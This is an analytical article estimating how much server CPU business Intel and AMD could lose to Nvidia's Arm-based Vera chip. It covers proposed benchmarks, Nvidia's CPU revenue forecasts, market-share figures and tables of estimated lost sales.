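The choice of CPU should matter least for graphics. The CPU loads the scene and the GPU draws it, so two servers with the same GPUs should finish a long rendering job in nearly the same time. A newer GPU improves such a server far more than a newer CPU does. Gupte's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* reports that the RTX Pro 6000 has up to five times the language-model throughput of its predecessor and analyzes genomes nearly seven times as fast.

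For simulation, the CPU's importance depends on the program. If the program does nearly all its calculations on the GPU, the CPU has little left to do. If important parts still run on the CPU, Vera's memory bandwidth could help a good deal, as it did in Phoronix's tests of scientific programs. But a company whose simulations run entirely on CPUs doesn't need a GPU server for them.

Agents that run a lot of code locally have the most to gain, especially if they compile large programs or search big document collections. An office agent that mostly calls outside services and waits for a large model has much less to gain. The retailer's agent that adds up invoices is probably closer to the office agent, unless it has to go through years of records.

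### Testing the same GPUs with each CPU

Independent testers haven't yet been able to settle how much the CPU matters in a GPU server. *NVIDIA Vera* (2026) compares the chip with Grace and with 96-core AMD and Intel CPUs, but its researchers had only an early sample with a single CPU and could not yet test Vera together with GPUs.

Giga Computing's Vera and Intel servers would suit such a test because both hold eight of the same GPU cards. Their network chips differ, so the tester should keep all the work inside each server. Both servers should run the same model, with the same GPU drivers and power limits. Adding two AMD servers, one with a fast chip and one with a dense, many-core chip, would show whether any advantage comes from Vera itself or just from newer or more numerous cores.

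Agents don't take the same steps every time, so the tester should replay recorded sessions, as Adiletta and colleagues did. Their software is public, but it replaces the GPU's work with simulated delays. A test of the whole server would have to make the GPUs generate as many tokens at each step as in the recording, then run the recorded tool call. The tester could also start from AA-AgentPerf, an open benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Nvidia describes the benchmark as based on realistic coding tasks, but the tester would have to make sure that the tools run on the server's CPU.

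The test should include sandbox start-up, which *AgentCgroup* found took 31 to 48 percent of a task's total time. The tester should time one agent alone, then add more until the typical wait passes a limit, say 30 seconds, and record how busy the GPUs are at that point. If the x86 server's GPUs are already almost constantly busy, replacing its CPUs with Vera can't add many more agents.

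## How much business Intel and AMD could lose

Even if Vera won every such test, Intel and AMD could lose only what customers spend on the CPUs in these servers. Martin discussed the announcement alongside much larger figures. Nvidia expects $20 billion of CPU revenue this year and thinks it can "more than double" that next year. Martin sees it coming close to Intel, which is on course for $27.1 billion of data-center revenue this year, mostly from CPUs. These figures reflect how fast Nvidia's CPU business has grown but reveal little about enterprise servers, and practically none of the $20 billion can come from the Vera RTX Pro line, which goes on sale in 2027.

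### What Nvidia counts as CPU revenue

Nvidia gave the forecast on its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". An analyst then asked whether this included the CPUs that Nvidia sells with its GPUs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said twice that the $20 billion was for standalone CPUs.

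Standalone Vera sales threaten Intel and AMD more directly than NVL72 sales do. A customer who buys a standalone Vera could have bought a Xeon or an EPYC instead, but the 36 Vera chips in an NVL72 come with the rack.

Huang seems to have been wrong, because Kress told Yahoo Finance the next day that standalone CPUs and those in the Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems would "together" come to $20 billion (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales*). Nvidia later confirmed that the figure covers both groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*. The sum therefore includes Grace, although Channel Dive attributed all of it to Vera.

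A leaked Morgan Stanley estimate puts the price of a Vera chip at about $5,000 for large cloud companies that buy it as part of an NVL72. At that price, the $20 billion total equals 4 million chips. Dean McCarron, who runs the CPU-tracking firm Mercury Research, told Tom's Hardware that he expects Nvidia's racks with GPUs alone to use "a number very near that" this fiscal year. If "very near" means 3.6 million, which is only a guess, the other 400,000 chips would bring in $2 billion.

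That remainder depends heavily on the price assigned to each chip. Nvidia sells a rack as one product, so it has to decide how much of the rack's price to count as CPU revenue. McCarron said this allocation would help determine whether Nvidia reached $20 billion. If Nvidia counted $4,000 for each of those 3.6 million chips, they would contribute $14.4 billion, and the standalone chips would have to bring in $5.6 billion.

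The public figures don't show how much of this comes from enterprises. Another analyst on the May call asked how CPU revenue divided between cloud giants and everyone else, and Huang described the two groups but didn't split the CPU figure. The largest cloud and internet companies provided $38 billion of the quarter's $75 billion in total data-center revenue. The other $37 billion came from a group that includes ordinary enterprises but also specialized AI clouds, whose spending had more than tripled in a year.

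### Which years Nvidia means

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so "this year" most likely means fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. McCarron reads it the same way. "Next year" would then be fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027 and includes the first sales of Vera RTX Pro servers.

Nvidia's forecast for the whole company makes the promised doubling look less dramatic. In November Kress predicted that total revenue would grow by 75 percent in fiscal 2028, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. If CPU revenue grew at the same rate, it would reach

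$20 billion × 1.75 = $35 billion

simply because Nvidia was selling more racks. To get past $40 billion, CPUs would have to bring in at least $5 billion more than that. Racks that contain only Vera chips could supply it, as could a higher price per chip. Enterprise servers could contribute too, but the forecast doesn't depend on them.

CPUs remain a small business for Nvidia. Its revenue for the first three quarters was $82 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion, according to the May call and the results Nvidia published in November, and it expects about $130 billion in the fourth. That would bring the year's total to about $424 billion, and $20 billion in CPU revenue is less than 5 percent of that. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported a different $20 billion figure, which is a single quarter's revenue from complete Vera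 Rubin systems, including their GPUs.

### Nvidia compared with Intel

Kress said in May that the $20 billion forecast would make Nvidia "the world-leading CPU supplier". This looked plausible for servers at the time. Tom's Hardware compared the forecast with 2025 revenue of $16.8 billion at Intel's data-center division and $16.6 billion at AMD's, and both of those figures include products other than CPUs.

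Martin estimates that Intel's data-center revenue will reach $27.1 billion this year, 61 percent more than in 2025. Nvidia would then lead in server CPU sales only if CPUs made up less than 74 percent of that revenue. The estimate relies on Intel's forecast that fourth-quarter sales would be a mid-teens percentage above the third quarter's, so the actual figure could still be higher or lower. Intel is well ahead if PCs are included, since its PC division took in another $8.1 billion in the third quarter alone. If Nvidia does reach $40 billion next year, it should pass Intel's data-center business unless that business grows by about half.

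Nvidia's expected CPU revenue is equal to two thirds of the x86 server CPU market, which Tom's Hardware values at about $30 billion. Most of that revenue is for chips in Nvidia's own racks, so it doesn't come out of the $30 billion, although the article's headline describes Nvidia as "capturing" two thirds of the market. Nvidia's expected sales are more modest in number of chips. Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million of their main server CPUs in 2025, five times the 4 million Nvidia chips in McCarron's calculation. Nvidia gets so much revenue from fewer chips because the estimated price of a Vera is roughly four times the average price of an EPYC (about $1,325) or a Xeon (about $1,125).

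### Three market figures that mislead

AMD supplied 35.5 percent of x86 server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mercury figures in Lilly (2026), *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*. That leaves 64.5 percent for Intel. Because Mercury's figure covers only x86, it doesn't measure the sales either company loses to Nvidia. If Intel sold 65 CPUs and AMD sold 35, and each then lost a tenth of its sales to Vera, Intel would sell 58.5 and AMD 31.5, but their shares would still be 65 and 35 percent. If Vera instead took ten sales from Intel alone, AMD's share would rise to 39 percent without AMD selling any more chips.

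Intel's and AMD's market shares also depend on what each company counts. Intel includes embedded CPUs for network and storage equipment in its data-center business, and AMD doesn't. Martin (2026) reported in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* that Mercury put AMD's share at 34.5 percent in the second quarter, but McCarron calculated that it would have been 46.4 percent without this difference.

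Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) counts 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter, 23 percent more than a year earlier. It puts AMD's share at 34.1 percent and Intel's at 65.9 percent. Those shares add up to 100 percent, so this count apparently leaves out Arm chips too. It also seems to include more kinds of x86 chip than McCarron's count of 20 million for 2025, because 8.13 million a quarter is more than 32 million a year. Like any count of chips, it gives an 8-core CPU the same weight as a 256-core one.

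The research firm IDC instead measures how much customers spend on whole servers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* that IDC found servers with Arm CPUs took over 45 percent of that spending, and attributes the result largely to GPU clusters. In an NVL72 rack, for example, the 36 Vera chips are worth $180,000 at $5,000 each. If the rack sold for $4 million (an invented price), CPUs would make up 4.5 percent of the price, but the entire $4 million would count as Arm revenue.

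The same thing will happen, on a smaller scale, with every Vera RTX Pro server. If a company buys one for $150,000 instead of an x86 model at the same price, IDC's method moves $150,000 from x86 to Arm, but Intel or AMD has lost only the sale of two CPUs, worth perhaps $10,000. Such figures will therefore make the damage look many times larger than it is.

If shipments of the main x86 server CPUs grow by 20 percent from 2025, Intel and AMD will ship about 24 million this year. With another 4 million from Nvidia, the shares would be roughly 14 percent for Nvidia, 30 percent for AMD and 55 percent for Intel. All three are somewhat too high because they leave out the Arm chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for themselves.

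### Growth during a shortage

Intel's share of all x86 CPUs, including those in PCs, fell to 69.3 percent in the second quarter, its first time below 70 percent since 1995. Intel also lost server share, but the market grew fast enough to make up for the loss, and Intel's data-center revenue rose 59 percent in the same quarter.

According to Mercury, server CPU shipments rose by nearly 20 percent in a year, while Intel's share fell from 72.8 to 65.5 percent. Intel therefore shipped about 8 percent more server CPUs than a year earlier, and AMD shipped about 52 percent more. For every 100 that the two companies had shipped a year earlier, Intel's shipments rose from 72.8 to about 78.6 (120 × 0.655) and AMD's from 27.2 to about 41.4.

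Intel's data-center revenue grew 59 percent from the year before, while its server CPU shipments grew 8 percent. Intel therefore earned roughly 47 percent more per server CPU. This figure is approximate because data-center revenue includes other products, but it suggests that most of the growth came from higher prices and more expensive models. In the third quarter, server CPU sales rose 20 percent from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

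Intel and AMD could probably have sold more server CPUs. Jon Peddie Research found that demand still exceeded supply in the third quarter. Martin noted that Intel has signed ten long-term supply agreements, including one with Google. Customers rarely make such commitments when chips are easy to get.

Under these conditions Nvidia can grow without reducing its rivals' sales. Suppose customers want 130 CPUs, and Intel and AMD together can make only 100. If Nvidia sells 20, Intel and AMD still sell all 100, and ten orders go unfilled. When an enterprise chooses Vera because it can't get a Xeon, Intel doesn't lose a sale, because it has already sold that Xeon to someone else. But if Intel and AMD later raise their output to 130 while demand stays the same, they will sell only 110 if Nvidia still sells 20.

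How long this lasts depends partly on Nvidia's supply. In May, Huang said he expected Nvidia to be "supply constrained throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin", and those systems use the same CPU as the enterprise servers. Nvidia has a reason to pair each scarce Vera chip with two of its most expensive GPUs in a rack before it supplies server makers.

How much business Intel and AMD lose also depends on how much the market grows. Kress put the market that Vera opens to Nvidia at $200 billion, without giving a date. That is nearly seven times the current x86 server market, so if Kress is right, all three companies could sell far more CPUs than they do now. Huang reasoned that the world will one day have billions of agents, each needing something like a PC to work on. One early sign against this growth is that the number of GPUs per CPU has gone up in cloud data centers that run AI models,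 according to Jon Peddie Research, although those data centers are still adding CPUs.

### What the RTX Pro servers put at risk

The sales that Intel and AMD could lose in this particular market are

servers sold per year × 2 CPUs × share that use Vera × price of an x86 CPU

There seems to be no public count of RTX Pro servers, so this estimate starts from an assumed sales volume. Nvidia says it is targeting the world's 3,000 largest companies. If each bought 33 servers a year, total sales would be about 100,000 servers. At an assumed average price of $100,000, the business would be worth $10 billion a year, which fits Nvidia's estimate that it would bring its partners "billions".

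The CPU price is also uncertain. Mercury's average of roughly $1,200 is probably too low for a GPU server, because it includes many small, cheap chips. The top models have list prices well above $10,000, but big server makers presumably pay less. The middle column below uses $5,000.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro servers sold per year | 50,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share that use Vera | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
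| Price of each x86 CPU | $1,200 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Sales lost by Intel and AMD | $12 million | $250 million | $3 billion |

In the middle estimate, Intel and AMD would lose 0.8 percent of the $30 billion x86 server market. In the high estimate they would lose 10 percent, which would be serious, but the 3,000 companies would each have to buy 100 servers a year, half of them with Vera, and many enterprises are reluctant to adopt Arm. That won't happen in 2027, because the servers will be on sale for only part of the year.

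Vera would have a limited effect on Intel and AMD even if all 100,000 servers in the middle column used it. The two companies would lose 200,000 CPU sales a year, worth $1 billion. The industry ships 200,000 server CPUs in a little over two days at the rate Jon Peddie Research reports.

The GPUs in these servers may cost Intel and AMD more revenue than Vera does. If a company replaces 100 ordinary two-CPU servers with 10 RTX Pro servers, as Nvidia suggests some could, Intel and AMD lose the chance to sell 200 replacement CPUs, worth $240,000 at $1,200 each. If the new servers use x86, Intel and AMD sell 20 CPUs at $5,000 each, or $100,000. If the servers use Vera, they sell none. The switch to GPUs therefore costs them $140,000 with either type of CPU, and Vera adds another $100,000.

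Standalone Vera chips in the cloud could take more business from Intel and AMD than the enterprise line. If Nvidia sells 400,000 of them this year and each replaces one $5,000 x86 chip, Intel and AMD would lose $2 billion in sales, eight times the middle estimate. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the chips will go to customers who couldn't get enough x86 chips. Even so, Nvidia and AMD are competing for more money in racks of CPUs for agents than in 2U and 4U servers.

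### Lower prices

Intel and AMD could keep nearly all their customers and still earn less if buyers used Vera to bargain for lower prices. A dollar of discounts reduces profit more than a dollar of lost sales, because the company still has to make the discounted chips. Suppose a $5,000 CPU costs $1,500 to make. Losing one sale reduces profit by $3,500, and a 10 percent discount reduces it by $500 per chip, so discounting seven chips does as much harm as losing one sale.

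The total depends on how far the discounts spread. In the middle case, 75,000 RTX Pro servers still use x86, and their 150,000 CPUs are worth $750 million. A 10 percent discount on those CPUs would cost Intel and AMD $75 million. A 2 percent discount on the entire x86 server market would cost them $600 million, more than twice the middle estimate of lost sales.

A discount that large seems unlikely for now. Dell or HPE can use Vera as a threat only when a customer's software runs on Arm, and the threat gives them little leverage while Intel and AMD can sell everything they make. The 47 percent rise in Intel's revenue per CPU suggests that its pricing power was growing in the months after Nvidia launched Vera.

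Nvidia doesn't appear to be starting a price war either. At an estimated $5,000 for the biggest cloud customers, Vera costs about $57 per core, almost exactly the public list price per core of AMD's 256-core Venice chip. Enterprises might well pay more for Vera, so a buyer comparing cost per core has no obvious reason to expect a bargain. If supply catches up with demand in 2027 or 2028, Intel and AMD will have to compete for orders again, and a third supplier will then matter more.

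### Relying on a rival

Until December Nvidia had no CPU of its own in the RTX Pro line, so it had no reason to care whether Intel or AMD supplied one. Now it could approve Vera models first, or give a discount to customers who buy its CPU and GPUs together. There is no evidence that it has done either, but Intel and AMD couldn't do much if it did.

Intel and AMD's best protection is Nvidia's interest in selling GPUs. A customer who insists on x86 and can't get it might buy another company's GPUs, and Nvidia would then lose the sale of up to eight GPUs by trying to sell two CPUs. That would be a bad trade, because CPUs bring in less than 5 percent of its revenue. Huang told analysts in May that Nvidia designs its products as a complete system and then takes them apart so that customers can combine them as they like. Continuing to offer x86 fits that approach.

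Intel depends on Nvidia more than AMD does. Its own data-center GPU is still at the sample stage, so for now it needs other companies' GPUs to get its CPUs into AI servers. Its partnership with Nvidia gives it some security but also ties it more closely to a competitor. AMD has its own Instinct GPUs, which chief executive Lisa Su has reportedly said could bring in more than $30 billion next year, as Martin noted. That would be almost twice what AMD's entire data-center business earned in 2025, and about 30 times the value of all the CPUs in the middle estimate's 100,000 servers.
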